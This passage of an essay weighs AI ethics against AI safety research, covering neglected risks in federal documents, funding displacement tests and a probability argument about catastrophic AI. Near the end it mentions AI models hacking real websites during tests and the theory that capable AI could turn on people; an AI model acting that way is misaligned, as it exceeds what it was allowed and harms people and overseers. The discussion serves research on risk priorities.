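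*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 684 federal documents, including enacted and proposed laws, for 24 types of risk. The documents covered security, reliability and weak governance the most. They seldom mentioned environmental damage, a concern of AI ethics, or danger from interactions between AI agents, a concern of AI safety. Since the neglected risks include concerns from both fields, the results suggest that neither conception is simply displacing the other.

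Some risks may lack attention for reasons unrelated to the rivalry. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI addiction and the loss of skills through AI use, suggests that companies and academics focus on risks that the law already covers, that affect profits or that are easy to identify. This would explain why both sides neglect slow and diffuse harms.

A difference in funding between two fields also doesn't show that one displaced the other, because it doesn't tell us how much each would have received without the other. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) rightly makes this point when comparing research on whether robots should have rights with research on biased algorithms. The two produced similar numbers of publications but differed greatly in funding and influence on policy.

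A better test would use a comparison group. Suppose a foundation raises its spending on safety from $10 million to $40 million and its spending on ethics from $10 million to $12 million. If similar foundations that ignored safety raised their spending on ethics from $10 million to $18 million over the same years, the first foundation's interest in safety probably kept its ethics spending about $6 million lower than it would otherwise have been, even though it rose. Researchers could do the same for expertise by comparing the careers of graduates from universities that did and did not open AI safety centres. For regulation, they could check whether agencies that took on AI safety duties then opened fewer discrimination cases than agencies that did not.

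### Dangers without precedent

Safety researchers object in turn that people who study only documented harm will miss a danger until it is too late. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers also complain that ethics researchers often dismiss catastrophe with words such as "fearmongering" instead of arguments. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how to assess risks in public debate, criticizes a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of doomsday and more discussion of "actual risks". That phrase implies that a risk becomes actual only once it has hurt somebody, but in Kaplan and Garrick's example, a man with a rattlesnake in his mailbox is in danger before he reaches in.

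*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) defends a focus on documented harm. It argues that after 60 years of AI research nobody had seen a system rapidly improve itself or scheme against people. It concludes that people should be less confident that a catastrophe is approaching, and that governments should deal first with harms they can already observe, such as lost jobs and bias.

How far belief in the danger should fall depends on what signs of it should have appeared by now. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to the theory that very capable AI will turn on people. If the theory implies that weaker systems would show no sign of this, 60 years without warning signs leave the probability at 10%. If it implies a 50% chance of clear warning signs by now, their absence lowers the probability to about 5%. Most safety researchers expect the danger to come from systems far more capable than those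 of past decades, so the long record is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

The record now also includes cases of Anthropic's models hacking real websites during tests. These cases fall far short of a plan to seize power, but researchers who want documented evidence can study them.

Häggström argues that AI safety is essential if the danger is real, but that even a small budget for it is too large if the danger is only "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI ethics researcher Meredith Whittaker has called it. Governments have to set budgets before anyone knows which is true, and databases that record only actual harm are a poor guide. A database that also recorded near misses would give both fields something to study, just as aviation investigators examine planes that almost collided.
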